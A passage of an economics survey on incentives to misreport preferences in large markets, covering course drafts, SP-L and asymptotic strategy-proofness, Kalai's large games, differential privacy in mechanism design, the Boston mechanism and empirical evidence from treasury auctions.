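In the Harvard Business School draft, students take turns picking one course at a time, and the order reverses after each round. Suppose each student takes two courses, and each of four courses has room for two thirds of the students. Two thirds of the submitted lists have course A first, and half of those have B second. The other third have B first and A second. A student who truly ranks B first and A second gets B in the first round if she reports honestly, but A is almost certainly full by her next turn. If she instead ranks A first and B second, she very probably gets both.

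The bidding points auction, which several business schools have used, gives each student a budget of points to divide among courses and fills the courses with the highest bidders. A student with 300 points who likes three courses equally would honestly bid 100 on each. If she knows that each course usually requires a bid of about 200, she should put all her points on one course instead, because her honest bids would get her nothing.

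To gain from these lies, a student needs to know only which schools or courses are popular, and previous years' results often show this. The information does not become less useful as the number of students grows.

The mechanisms in the right-hand column give each participant her favourite option at common prices, or satisfy one of the two envy conditions in some other way. For the Walrasian mechanism, envy is about trades rather than final bundles. A poor trader may envy a rich trader's consumption, but she doesn't prefer the rich trader's trades to her own, because she could have made them at the same prices if her endowment allowed them.

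Random reports also make lying less of a danger in fragile exchange economies, where a slight change can make the price jump from 1 to 3. They shift excess demand per trader by an amount of order 1/√n, whereas a single lie shifts it by only order 1/n, so the lie rarely determines whether the lower equilibrium exists. When it does, the gain from lying can be as large as in a small market. According to Azevedo and Budish, Probabilistic Serial is the only mechanism in the right-hand column that is also asymptotically strategy-proof.

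The classification of deferred acceptance depends on how Azevedo and Budish model a large market. They divide participants into a fixed number of groups, whose members are equally attractive partners, and break ties by lottery. Participants can misreport their preferences but not their group. If City preferred the doctor matched to a hospital in its own group with a lower lottery number, that doctor would also prefer City, because the lottery breaks her tie between the two hospitals. The matching would then be unstable, so this kind of envy cannot occur. As the market grows, every hospital has many close substitutes. The result therefore does not cover the earlier example of a country of isolated towns, where hospitals have no such substitutes.

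### Why incentives in large economies rule out envy

Envy-freeness is a convenient way to prove SP-L, but Jackson and Kremer (2003) had already shown in *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies* that designers in a wide class of large economies cannot avoid it. Liu and Pycia later used the same argument, which is that when one report hardly affects the overall outcome, anybody who envied Farah could get almost exactly what she gets by copying her report.

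In Jackson and Kremer's model, people have public labels, such as age or endowment, and private types. There is also a common state of the world, such as a boom or a recession, and types are independent given the label and the state. A designer wants outcomes that converge to a limit as the economy grows. Jackson and Kremer prove that a mechanism can come arbitrarily close to these outcomes while keeping honest reporting optimal, even for people who learn the state, only if envy between people with the same label disappears in the limit.

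The condition about people who learn the state prevents the designer from exploiting small differences in beliefs. Otherwise the mechanism could offer side bets on the state, at odds that lead each type to accept only the bet meant for her. Such bets can deter Dora from imitating Farah, but they stop working if Dora learns the state. The theorem also requires the mechanism to treat people with the same label and type the same way. A rule that always gives everything to one named person would be strategy-proof, but everyone else would envy that person.

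The theorem severely limits how public projects can be funded. Suppose a project costs 1 per person, and half the people value it at 3 and half at 0.5. It is worth building, since the average value is 1.75. Everybody enjoys the same project, so anyone who pays more than others envies them. In a large economy, everybody must therefore pay nearly the same. If people may refuse to take part, the charge cannot exceed 0.5, which covers only half the cost.

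Jackson and Kremer sketch a mechanism for the converse when the designer can exclude people from the goods. It picks √n people at random (1,000 out of a million) and fixes their outcomes in advance so that they have no reason to lie. Their reports reveal the state with high probability. Everybody else then chooses from the designer's intended menu for that state, and if the intended outcomes are free of envy, each person chooses the item meant for her. The designer must still ensure that the goods balance, as in the exchange mechanism of Córdoba and Hammond.

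### Where the criterion stops working

The assumption of independent draws can be relaxed to allow some correlation. A bidder may believe that the others' values are independent draws from one full-support distribution in a boom and from another in a recession. If she doesn't know which state the economy is in, she regards their values as correlated. Once the market is large, a lie gains her little in either state, so it gains her little on average.

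Knowing the exact composition of the market matters more. Suppose a seller of k units invites k people with value 1 and k with value 0 to a lowest-winning-bid auction, and everyone knows this. A bidder with value 1 can't tell which of the others have value 1, but she knows that exactly k − 1 of them do. If the others bid honestly, she therefore gains by bidding 0.01, as in the opening section, however large the auction is.

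SP-L also holds the distribution fixed while the market grows. In the auction with two units per bidder, a single rival with modest demand made the lie useless. If the chance that a rival wants only one unit is 1/n instead of 1 per cent, the probability that all of them want two stays near 37 per cent however large n is. Every distribution in this sequence can have full support, but the probability of the rare types falls as fast as the market grows.

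Having many possible types causes a similar difficulty. Students can rank ten schools in more than 3.6 million ways, so in a city with 80,000 students most rankings never occur. The proof compares a student who lies with students who honestly submit the same ranking, and usually there would be no such students. Students may still gain nothing by lying, but the theorem gives no useful bound on the gain in a city of that size.

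Voting shows a different kind of limit. Everyone gets the same election result, so nobody envies anyone, and the theorem classifies every anonymous voting rule as SP-L. A supporter of a hopeless candidate is unlikely to change the result by switching to her second choice. But she is unlikely to achieve anything by voting honestly either, and in the rare event that her vote matters, switching may be clearly better. A vanishing gain from misreporting is reassuring only if an honest report still benefits the participant, as it does in a market where her report determines which goods she gets.

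The SP-L criterion does not cover participants who see the others' reports. Azevedo and Budish show that honesty is safe for them too if an SP-L mechanism is equicontinuous, which makes it asymptotically strategy-proof. Equicontinuity is like Liu and Pycia's regularity, except that it also compares markets of different sizes.

The argument resembles Liu and Pycia's, which replaces a clumped list with a diverse one. If a participant could gain more than a fixed amount from some lie in ever larger markets, some full-support distribution would be very close to infinitely many of the lists on which the lie worked. By continuity, the lie would also be profitable against random draws from that distribution, which SP-L rules out. The uniform-price auction is not equicontinuous, so a bidder who sees the other bids may still find a profitable lie.

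### How much a liar needs to know

Some participants know what a few others will report, which puts them between those who know only a distribution and those who know every report. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure how many reports a participant has to know before she can lie without risk. They call a lie safe if it never leaves her worse off than the truth, whatever the unknown reports are. A mechanism's degree of truthfulness is the smallest number of known reports that can make some lie both safe and sometimes profitable. If no such number exists, the mechanism is strategy-proof and its degree is n, the number of participants.

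A first-price auction of a single good has degree 0. An honest winner pays her full value and gains nothing, so bidding slightly less can't hurt her. If the winner gets a discount of 10 per cent, an honest winner gains something and would risk losing it by bidding less, but the degree rises only to 1. A bidder with value 90 who knows that a rival will bid 95 can safely bid 98, because she pays 88.20 if she wins and nothing if she loses.

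Charging the winner an average of her own bid and the second-highest bid raises the degree to n − 1. A bidder must know all the other bids to bid below her value safely, but she may still want to take the risk. Suppose there are ten bidders, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the price is the simple average and the others bid honestly. Bidding about 95 per cent of her value then raises a bidder's expected surplus by 23 per cent, even though the auction's degree is 9 out of a possible 10.

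Deferred acceptance shows the opposite pattern. Hartman and colleagues find that, however many people take part, its degree is between 1 and 3 if participants may declare partners unacceptable, and at most 5 if they may not. The earlier example of City, which wants Ben but gets Ana, shows why knowing three reports can be enough. If City knows the lists of Ana, Ben and Lake, it can safely claim that only Ben is acceptable. Ana then goes to Lake, which likes her best, and Ben comes to City. No other doctor or hospital can prevent this, even in a market of a million. Under SP-L this danger counts for little, because three lists rarely fit together in this way in a large random market, but a hospital that knows of such a case can misreport without risk.

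The Boston mechanism has a risk-avoiding truthfulness (RAT) degree of at most 2, so this measure hardly separates it from deferred acceptance, although only deferred acceptance is SP-L. Hartman and colleagues count the reports a participant must know in the case most favourable to her, but leave out how often that case occurs and how much she would gain. They suggest defining a "RAT-degree in the large" to include such probabilities.

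## How much continuity is needed, and how noise can supply it, 2004 to 2019

Under SP-L, a participant who sees the others' reports may still gain by misreporting if her own report decides which way the outcome jumps. Similarly, in games generally, a player who chose well with the information she had may want to revise her choice once she sees what everybody else did. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, found conditions under which such regret disappears as the number of players grows.

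### Equilibria without regret

Kalai (2002), in a draft of *Large Robust Games*, illustrates the idea with people buying computers. Each player chooses computer I or computer M. She is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of the other players, and knows only her own preference. She gets 0.1 if she chooses the computer she prefers, plus 0.9 times the share of other players who choose the same computer as she does. If all the others pick their favourite, she expects them to split evenly between I and M, so she does best to pick her own favourite.

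With two players, this equilibrium often ends in regret. A player who picks I gets only 0.1 if the other picks M, when she could have had 0.9 by also picking M. With many players, she regrets picking I only if more than five ninths of the others pick M. This has a probability of about 14 per cent with 100 other players and about 1 in 4,500 with 1,000.

Kalai's theorem covers a wide family of games with finitely many types and actions, in which players may have different payoffs and draw their types from different distributions. The types must be independent. Each player's payoff may depend on the other players only through the shares of them that have each type and take each action, and it must satisfy a continuity condition called uniform equicontinuity:

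for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every player in a game of any size, a change of less than δ in these shares changes her payoff by less than ε.

Under these conditions, in every equilibrium of every game in the family with n or more players, the probability that some player could gain more than ε by revising her action after seeing all types and actions is at most A·Bⁿ. The constants A and B, with B below 1, may depend on ε but not on the game or the equilibrium. The law of large numbers keeps the actual shares close to the expected ones, and continuity then keeps payoffs close to what the players expected when they chose.

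The condition fails in Match the Expert, an example from *Structural Robustness of Large Games* (Kalai, 2006). Each player chooses one of two computers, and those who choose the better one get 1 while the rest get 0. Only player 1 knows which is better. In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses the better computer and all the others toss a coin. Once they see player 1's choice, about half of them want to switch, however many players there are. Player 1 is only one of n players, but a change in her type switches every other player's payoff between 0 and 1.

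Independence matters too. In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) describe people deciding whether to go out on an evening when the television programme may be good or bad. On average, two thirds of them know its quality and go out only if it is bad. The rest don't know, and want to go out only if fewer than half of the others do. So at least about two thirds of people stay at home if the programme is good, and at least about two thirds go out if it is bad. Whatever the uninformed people decide, they regret it on about half of all evenings. Adding more people does not help, because the informed ones all respond to the same fact.

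Many auctions violate Kalai's continuity condition because a small change in the bids can make the price jump. But Kalai (2001) points out in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* that payoffs need to be continuous only near the play that is likely in equilibrium. In the opening section's coin auction, for example, the price jumps when half the bidders have value 1. The chance of a profitable lie falls only like 1/√n if the expected share of such bidders is one half, but exponentially if it is 0.6.

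The exponential rate is useful because people rarely report at the same time or with complete information about each other. A school board may collect applications over several weeks, during which parents talk and change their minds. Partial information can cause regret more often than full information does. Kalai gives the example of a parent who does not insure a child's car, and who will probably never learn of an accident but will worry every night the child is late.

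Let ρ be the probability that any player, once she has full information, regrets her action by more than ε. Suppose a player with partial information could gain more than ε + ζ on average by changing her plan. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability that she would regret her action by more than ε if she knew everything must exceed ζ. Such a situation therefore arises with probability at most ρ/ζ for a given player, and at most nρ/ζ for at least one of the n players. This bound still goes to zero if ρ falls exponentially with n, but it would grow, and so be useless, if ρ fell only like 1/√n.

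A related property is that an equilibrium can withstand some players behaving erratically. Suppose no player's action can change another's payoff by more than 1/10,000. If 50 players depart from the equilibrium, they change the payoff from each of any other player's actions by at most 0.005, so that player can gain at most 0.01 by switching. Gradwohl and Kalai call this fault tolerance and describe conditions under which an equilibrium can withstand arbitrary behaviour by a fixed fraction of the players.

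Kalai's theorem starts from an equilibrium, so it supports honest reporting only in mechanisms where that is already an equilibrium. It also assumes that the players know the distribution of types. Azevedo and Budish's result for equicontinuous SP-L mechanisms needs neither assumption and holds for every list of reports, whereas Kalai's can fail with a tiny probability.

### Noise added by the designer

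A designer can make a discontinuous mechanism continuous by adding randomness. Suppose a seller can supply any number of copies of a film and wants to charge either 0.5 or 1. Of 1,000 buyers, 501 report a value of 1 and 499 report 0.5. A price of 1 earns 501 and a price of 0.5 earns 500, so the seller charges 1. If one of the 501 reports 0.5 instead, the two prices earn the same. If the seller then picks the lower price, that buyer gains 0.5 by misreporting, because anyone can buy at the posted price regardless of their report.

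Differential privacy limits the effect of any one report. Computer scientists developed it to restrict the harm that people suffer when an algorithm uses their data, as Aaron Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, explains. A random mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two lists of reports x and x′ that differ in one person's report and for every set S of outcomes,

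Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Here ε is a number that the designer chooses. (The definition in Ligett (2016), *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, compares lists that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data. Changing a report amounts to one removal and one addition, which doubles ε.)

In 2007, McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that participants in such a mechanism have little incentive to lie. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let U be a participant's expected utility if she is honest. A lie raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so it gives her an expected utility of at most e^ε·U. Her gain is therefore at most

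(e^ε − 1)·U ≤ e^ε − 1,

which is about 0.01 at ε = 0.01. The bound holds for any number of participants and any list of reports, so it also protects honesty when a participant sees all the other reports. Their preferences need not be diverse.

Small groups have little to gain either. If k people change their reports together, the factor is at most e^(kε), so at ε = 0.01 ten conspirators can each gain at most about 0.11. With 100 conspirators the bound is 1.7, which is no restriction on a scale from 0 to 1.

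The seller can achieve differential privacy with McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, which chooses outcome t with a probability proportional to

exp(ε·u(x, t)/(2Δu)).

Here u(x, t) is the score of outcome t when the reports are x, and Δu is the most that one report can change any score. In the film example, the score is revenue and Δu is 1. At ε = 0.01, the mechanism charges 1 with probability 0.50125 if all 501 buyers are honest, and with probability 0.5 if one of them lies. That buyer's expected gain from lying falls from 0.5 to about 0.0006.

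The noise sometimes makes the mechanism choose the less profitable price. If 700 of the 1,000 buyers report 1, the higher price earns 700 and the lower one 500, but the mechanism still picks the lower price 27 per cent of the time. With 10,000 buyers in the same proportions, it picks the lower price less than once in 20,000 sales. The noise therefore limits the gain from lying in a market of any size, and costs the seller little revenue in a large one. If the seller lets ε fall like 1/√n, both the gain from lying and the loss of revenue vanish as the market grows.

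Random reports from other participants provide similar noise, but they hide a lie only when the empirical distribution is typical. Differential privacy limits the effect of a lie on every outcome, including unusual ones. The designer adds the noise, so it works even if all the other participants make the same report.

### If every report is nearly optimal

The bound of e^ε − 1 also limits how much a participant can gain by reporting truthfully instead of lying. Every report is therefore nearly optimal, and participants have little reason to prefer the true one. A film buyer who reports a random number loses almost nothing, but if thousands of buyers do this, the seller learns nothing about demand.

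One reply is that lying takes effort. A participant who already knows her preferences can report them, while finding a profitable lie takes information and calculation, and that effort may outweigh the gain. This makes honesty plausible, but the argument doesn't apply if a participant dislikes revealing her preferences or can't be bothered to work them out.

Kobbi Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a stronger remedy, in which the designer replaces the private mechanism, with a small probability, with one that penalizes lying. Suppose that one time in ten, the film seller draws a random price between 0 and 1 for each buyer and sells her a copy exactly if her report is at least that price. A buyer with value 1 who reports 0.5 then misses all the sales at prices between 0.5 and 1. She loses 0.125 on average when the random price is used, so her expected loss is 0.0125. The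 private mechanism, which runs the other nine times, can give her an expected gain from lying of at most about 0.009, so honesty is strictly better.

The seller forgoes the best price in one sale out of ten. In a larger market ε can be smaller, so the seller can use the random prices less often. But the remedy works only if types are clearly distinct. The loss from a lie under random prices is half the square of its size, so very small lies might still be profitable.

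### Private allocations

The objection is weaker when a report determines what the participant herself receives, but full differential privacy would rule out most such mechanisms. If Dora gets a room in North Hall with probability 0.9 when she asks for one, then at ε = 0.01 she must still get one with probability at least 0.89 when she asks for South Hall instead.

In 2014 Michael Kearns and co-authors therefore proposed joint differential privacy, which applies the bound only to what the other participants receive. Dora's report can affect her own room without limit, but it can change the probability of any combination of rooms for everyone else by a factor of at most e^ε. Regular mechanisms also restrict only a report's effect on others, but only in the limit of small changes, whereas joint differential privacy bounds the effect of one report in a market of any size.

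Joint differential privacy limits what a participant can gain by changing the aggregate, but honesty is only safe if she also cannot gain while the aggregate stays fixed. Suppose a university adds noise to the numbers of requests, uses the noisy numbers to calculate token prices that are ε-differentially private, and gives each student her favourite lottery at those prices. Lying cannot get Dora a better lottery at any given prices, because an honest report already gets her the best one she can buy with her tokens. A lie can change the prices, but it raises the probability of any list of prices by a factor of at most e^ε, so her gain is again at most e^ε − 1. Her honest report can now make a large difference to her, however, because it determines whether she gets the room she wants.

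The noisy prices may not match supply and demand exactly. To hide one person's effect on a single count at ε = 0.01, the university can add noise with an average size of about 100. That is 10% of a market of 1,000 but 0.01% of a market of a million, so a large university system could cover the errors by holding back a few rooms. The random grid of Nguyen and colleagues uses randomness in a similar way, but there one person's report usually leaves the prices unchanged.

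Kearns and his co-authors studied services that collect reports and recommend an action to each person, such as a route through traffic, which the person may ignore. If the recommendations are jointly private, a driver who lies barely changes the routes that others receive. If following the recommendations is also an equilibrium for the reported preferences, the route she is given when she reports truthfully is already a best reply to those routes, so she gains almost nothing by misreporting or taking another road.

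### Inferring the distribution from the reports

A designer can also start with a mechanism in which people misreport in equilibrium and turn it into one in which they can be honest. In the previous section's pay-as-bid auction, the seller bids on everybody's behalf, and honest bidders overpay if the others' reports are lower than the seller expected. Azevedo and Budish solve this problem by using the reports in place of the seller's belief.

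1. Participants report their types, and the mechanism calculates the empirical distribution F of the reports.
2. It finds the strategies that participants would use in equilibrium in the original mechanism if they all knew that types were independent draws from F.
3. It plays those strategies on the participants' behalf.

Φ denotes the original mechanism, and σ_μ denotes its equilibrium strategies in the large-market limit when types come from distribution μ. If the reports are t, the new mechanism produces the outcome Φ(σ_F(t)).

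The construction needs one equilibrium for each possible distribution, and this family of equilibria must be continuous. The family is continuous at μ₀ if

for every ε > 0 there are a market size n₀ and a neighbourhood N of μ₀ such that, if n ≥ n₀ and the empirical distribution of types lies in N, replacing everybody's strategies σ_μ by σ_μ′ changes each participant's outcome by less than ε, for all μ and μ′ in N.

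The types stay the same in this comparison. Only the belief behind the strategies changes, from μ to μ′.

Azevedo and Budish prove that if the family is continuous at every distribution with full support, the new mechanism is SP-L. If people report honestly, it also produces the same outcomes in the limit as the original mechanism's equilibrium. In the proof, they consider a participant of type t who expects the others' reports to be independent draws from a distribution m.

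In a large market, F is very likely to be close to m, whatever she reports. By continuity, the outcome is then close to what the mechanism would produce with the strategies σ_m. If she reports t′, she therefore gets nearly what type t′ gets in the equilibrium for m. In equilibrium, type t cannot do better by acting like type t′, so she cannot gain by reporting t′. If m is the true distribution, the outcome of honest reporting is also the equilibrium outcome of the original mechanism.

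This argument works even if the other participants lie. The mechanism bids or applies for them as if their reports were true, so their actual preferences don't affect her, provided her payoff doesn't depend on them directly, as it might if she planned to resell what she was bidding for. In standard theory, a mechanism can also play an equilibrium on the participants' behalf, but its designer has to know the true distribution in advance.

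### The one-round Boston mechanism

Azevedo and Budish apply their theorem to a simplified Boston mechanism. Each student applies to one school. If the school has too many applicants, it holds a lottery, and the losers get no seat. If a school has seats for a share q of all students and a share a apply, each applicant's chance of admission is q/a or 1, whichever is smaller.

Suppose schools A and B each have seats for a sixth of the students, and there are three equally common types.

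| Type | Utility of A | Utility of B | Expected utility, new mechanism | Expected utility, deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.317 | 0.275 |
| Flexible | 1 | 0.9 | 0.317 | 0.325 |
| Keen on B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.352 | 0.333 |

If everybody applies to their favourite school, the chances are 1/4 at A and 1/2 at B, as in the previous section's example, so a flexible student prefers to apply to B. If all flexible students did that, B would become too crowded. In equilibrium, a share s of them applies to B, which makes the chances

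1/(4 − 2s) at A and 1/(2 + 2s) at B.

Flexible students are indifferent when the chance of admission at A is 0.9 times the chance at B. This gives s ≈ 0.42 and chances of 0.317 at A and 0.352 at B. The new mechanism calculates these numbers from the reports, sends 42 per cent of the flexible students to B and sends everyone else to their favourite school. A flexible student can't gain by claiming to be keen on either school, since both applications are worth 0.317 to her. A student keen on A would lose by claiming to be flexible, because the mechanism might then send her to B.

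Now suppose half of the students who are keen on B claim to be keen on A. The reported shares become 1/2 keen on A, 1/3 flexible and 1/6 keen on B. The mechanism then sends 92 per cent of the flexible students to B, and the chances at A and B remain 0.317 and 0.352. If it had kept sending 42 per cent of them to B, the chances would be 0.241 and 0.543. A flexible student would then get about 0.345 by reporting honestly and 0.489 by claiming to be keen on B.

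The theorem applies because the admission chances are unique and continuous for every full-support distribution. To see why they are unique, suppose two equilibria had different chances, and take all the schools where the chance is higher in the first equilibrium. These schools are more attractive there relative to the rest, so they attract at least as many applicants in total as in the second. But a higher chance at each of them requires fewer applicants, which is a contradiction. Equilibria may still differ in which students apply where.

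The result resembles the pseudomarket of Hylland and Zeckhauser. In effect, each student has one token, which buys either a 0.317 chance of A or a 0.352 chance of B, and the mechanism chooses the better option for her. This favours students with strong preferences. In the table, average utility is 0.328 under the new mechanism and 0.311 under deferred acceptance with a single lottery for both schools, although the flexible students do slightly worse under the new mechanism.

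Some economists had defended the Boston mechanism because its equilibria can give students higher welfare than deferred acceptance. Critics answered that parents would have to know the distribution of preferences and work out the equilibrium, which would hurt those who could not. With the construction, parents no longer have to do this, but they have to trust a calculation they may not understand and report how much they like each school, not just rank the schools. Azevedo and Budish say that if the welfare gain is small, deferred acceptance is probably the better choice because it is simpler.

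### Jumps on a knife edge

Continuity of the equilibria is a strong assumption that both uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions violate. A small change in beliefs usually changes bids only slightly, but even a slight change in bids can change the price or who wins a unit. Azevedo and Budish therefore also prove a version of the theorem for quasi-continuous families of equilibria, which may have jumps as long as reports are unlikely to fall at a jump.

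A family is quasi-continuous if, for every full-support distribution μ₀ and every ε > 0, some neighbourhood of μ₀ can be divided into finitely many open regions and a boundary set so that two conditions hold. First, when types are drawn independently from μ₀, the probability that their empirical distribution lies within 1/n of the boundary tends to zero. Second, in a large enough market, outcomes vary by less than ε within each region, even if both the belief behind the strategies and the other participants' types change. Quasi-continuity is stricter within a region than the plain continuity condition, which allows only the belief to change, but it permits outcomes to jump between regions.

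The uniform-price auction in the previous section, where the price is equally likely to be $10 or $9, has this structure. Each price has its own region, and random reports rarely fall at the edge between the two regions, where one bidder could choose the price.

The theorem's conclusion is weaker in this case. At distributions where the original equilibria are continuous, the new mechanism still reproduces their outcomes in the limit. Elsewhere it produces a lottery over the equilibrium outcomes for distributions very close to μ₀. In the auction, for example, the lottery could give equal chances to the $10 and $9 outcomes. A participant's report hardly affects the odds of landing in each region, and truthful reporting is nearly optimal within each one, so the new mechanism is SP-L.

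Azevedo and Budish give an example in which the construction fails. Each participant asks for one of two objects and also sends the message "fine" or "no fine". Participants value their favourite object at 1 and the other at 0. If everybody sends "no fine", nobody pays. If anybody sends "fine", the people who asked for object 1 pay 10 when there is an odd number of them, and the people who asked for object 2 pay 10 otherwise.

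Suppose each object is about equally popular. In the equilibria of the example, people ask for their favourite object. They also send "fine" exactly when the expected number of fans of object 1, which is n times the probability of being such a fan, is an odd whole number. The actual number is random and about equally likely to be odd or even. When the fines apply, both groups of fans therefore face about the same risk, so asking for one's favourite is optimal.

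The new mechanism uses the actual number of people who report preferring object 1 instead of the expected number. It sends "fine" exactly when that number is odd, and the rule then fines those people. Someone who honestly reports preferring object 1 pays 10 half the time, so her expected utility is −4. Claiming to prefer object 2 gives her 0. The family is not quasi-continuous because odd and even numbers alternate everywhere, so no region is free of jumps.

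This example shows that the construction can fail without a condition such as quasi-continuity. It does not rule out another SP-L mechanism that reproduces the equilibrium outcomes, and it is far from any real market. Azevedo and Budish leave open exactly when a designer can require SP-L in a large market without any loss. They would also like conditions on the mechanism itself, because applying their theorem requires first finding the mechanism's equilibria for every distribution of types.

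### The continuity conditions compared

The conditions in the table differ in what may change and what must then stay nearly the same. Some ensure honest reporting only when combined with other assumptions.

| Condition | What varies | What must respond smoothly | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous price correspondence (Postlewaite and Roberts) | Distribution of traders' preferences and endowments | Set of market-clearing prices | One trader's gain from lying vanishes along the sequence of economies |
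| Regular mechanism (Liu and Pycia) | Reports of a small share of participants | Everybody else's chances | Mechanisms that are also symmetric, asymptotically efficient and asymptotically strategy-proof give nearly the same chances |
| Uniform equicontinuity (Kalai) | Shares of other players with each type and action | Each player's payoff, with one standard for all market sizes | With independent types, regret after equilibrium play becomes exponentially unlikely |
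| Equicontinuous SP-L mechanism (Azevedo and Budish) | Empirical distribution of reports and market size | Outcome for each report | Asymptotic strategy-proofness |
| Differential privacy (McSherry and Talwar) | One report | Probability of every outcome | No lie gains more than e^ε − 1 in a market of any size |
| Joint differential privacy (Kearns and co-authors) | One report | Probability of every combination of outcomes for the others | Nearly honest incentives if participants also get their best option given the aggregate |
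| Continuous family of equilibria (Azevedo and Budish) | Belief behind the equilibrium strategies | Each participant's outcome | An SP-L mechanism with the same outcomes in the limit |
| Quasi-continuous family (Azevedo and Budish) | Beliefs and types within a region | Each participant's outcome within that region | An SP-L mechanism whose outcomes may be a lottery over nearby equilibrium outcomes |

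## What participants do: field and laboratory evidence up to 2026

A theorem can limit how much a participant gains by misreporting, but it doesn't determine whether she misreports. She may misreport for almost no gain because she misunderstands the rules, or report honestly because finding a profitable lie is too much trouble. Both the possible gain and the behaviour are hard to study outside the laboratory because researchers usually see people's reports but not their true preferences.

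### What treasury bidders can gain by shading

Economists who study treasury auctions work backwards from the bids to the values. Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang (2017), in *Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the U.S. Treasury Auction System*, examine 975 uniform-price auctions in which the US Treasury sold $27.3 trillion of debt between July 2009 and October 2013. They assume that every bidder bids as profitably as she can with the information she has. To work out what a bidder could expect, they repeatedly draw rival bids from the same auction and calculate how much the price would rise if she asked for slightly more. In simplified form, the value she puts on the last unit she asks for is then

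value = expected price + (quantity she asks for × rise in the price per extra unit).

The second term measures the bidder's incentive to shade her bid. Suppose an extra $100 million of demand would raise the price by 0.1 cents per $100 of debt. The term is then 3 cents for a dealer who wants $3 billion of the debt and 0.03 cents for a fund that wants $30 million.

In the estimates for the US auctions, large bidders shade their bids more. The Treasury expects about 20 banks and brokers, called primary dealers, to bid in every auction, and each asks for 10 to 20 per cent of the issue on average. In auctions of notes, which mature after 2 to 10 years, primary dealers shade by 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than other institutions that bid directly, and by 13 more than customers who bid through a dealer. In auctions of bills, which mature within a year, the differences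 are only 1.9 and 3.5 basis points.

The amounts at stake are small. Over the whole period, primary dealers earned a surplus of about $6.3 billion, or 2.3 cents for every $100 of debt sold, and all the other bidders together earned $1.6 billion. An honest bidder never loses money in a uniform-price auction, so a bidder's gain from shading cannot exceed her surplus. Some of the debt goes to bidders who value it less than others do, which wastes about 2 basis points on average.

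Azevedo and Budish describe shading in uniform-price treasury auctions as negligible with as few as 13 bidders. That description fits small bidders better than primary dealers. The earlier formula for demand reduction implies that a dealer who buys a tenth of the issue keeps her incentive to shade no matter how many small customers join the auction.

Korea's treasury switched its auctions from pay-as-bid to uniform pricing in August 2000. *The Effect of Auction Format on Efficiency and Revenue* (Kang and Puller, 2008) compares 10 auctions before the change with 20 after it. On average, 28 institutions bid in each of the earlier auctions and 25 in each of the later ones.

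Two of these bidders show how bidding differs under the two rules. In a pay-as-bid auction in November 1999, one institution bid about 10,005 won for its first block of bonds, which Kang and Puller estimate it valued at 10,058, though with a very large margin of error. Its lower bids were within 1 won of its estimated values. In a uniform-price auction in January 2002, another institution bid its full value for its first block but 0.57 won below its value for its third. Both patterns fit the incentives described earlier. A bidder who pays her own bid shades most on units she values far above the cutoff, while a bidder who pays a uniform price shades on units beyond her first.

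On average, shading reduced revenue in Korea's uniform-price auctions by only 0.027 per cent. It also changed who won: large institutions submitted 55 per cent of all bids, but 70 per cent of the losing bids that would have won if everyone had been honest. This misallocation reduced total surplus by 0.042 per cent, compared with 0.002 per cent in the pay-as-bid auctions. The pay-as-bid rule thus allocated the bonds slightly better, even though it gives even price-takers a reason to misreport. This is compatible with Swinkels's theorem on pay-as-bid auctions, since bidders can shade heavily and still win in order of their values. But Korea used the two rules at different times, so changes in the market may explain part of the difference.

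The choice of auction rule also matters little in Turkey, which used pay-as-bid auctions. Hortaçsu and McAdams (2010), in *Mechanism Choice and Strategic Bidding in Divisible Good Auctions*, estimate that another format would raise bidders' expected surplus by at most 0.02 per cent and would not significantly increase revenue.

The case for uniform pricing may rest more on who takes part. Pay-as-bid auctions were long the norm. Microeconomic Insights' *US Treasury auctions* cites a 1997 survey in which 39 of 42 countries used them. Milton Friedman objected that they favour specialists, who can guess where the market will clear. When the US Treasury tried uniform pricing for some of its notes in the 1990s, its study found no significant difference in revenue, but a broader range of bidders won debt and the top dealers won a smaller share.

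### Honest bids in a small auction

The US and Korean estimates cannot show whether bidders shade their bids, because the method assumes that they respond perfectly to their incentives. If a bidder with some influence on the price bids her true value, the method gives an estimate above that value.

Grace (2024), in *Competing models of the Bank of England's liquidity auctions*, tests this assumption with data from 24 uniform-price auctions in which the Bank of England lent money to financial institutions between June 2010 and May 2012. Each auction had only about eight bidders. For loans against the most liquid collateral, each bidder asked for about 14 per cent of the maximum supply on average.

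Grace's test assumes that competition affects how much a bank shades its bid, but not how much it needs the money. Suppose banks value a loan at 30 basis points, and shade their bids by 6 when they have few rivals and by 2 when they have many. Their bids then rise from 24 to 28 as competition increases, and a researcher who took these bids as honest would conclude that loans become more valuable when more banks take part. If the banks instead always bid an honest 30, a researcher who added 6 or 2 to correct for shading would conclude that the value of a loan falls from 36 to 32.

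A model of bidding fits better if the bidders' values it implies depend less on competition. By this test, honest bidding fits the Bank of England's auctions better than the standard model of strategic, risk-neutral bidders.

A vanishing gain cannot explain this, because Grace estimates that honest bidders gave up at least about 5 per cent of the surplus they could have earned. The effort of working out the best bid may have outweighed that gain. They may also have disliked risk, since a bank that shades its bid can lose a loan it needs. Large firms have more to gain from working out a good strategy, and Grace cites studies of the Texas electricity market in which they bid close to the most profitable way, while small firms persistently do not.

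Her test compares only two models, and both could be wrong. It also assumes that one bank's information doesn't affect how much another bank values a loan.

Honesty is also hard to define when bidders submit only a few prices, as they do in most of these auctions. In *Discrete Bids and Empirical Inference in Divisible Good Auctions*, Kastl (2011) points out that a bidder may then bid more than her value. Suppose a bidder values one unit at 10 and a second at 6.50, but can name only one price, and the market price will be 5 or 7 with equal probability. If she bids 6.50 for two units, she buys them only when the price is 5, and her expected surplus is 3.25. If she bids 8 for two units, she also buys them when the price is 7, gaining 3 on the first unit and losing 0.50 on the second, so her expected surplus rises to 4.50. Bidding 8 for a single unit would give her an expected surplus of only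 4.

### Schools and courses where lies pay

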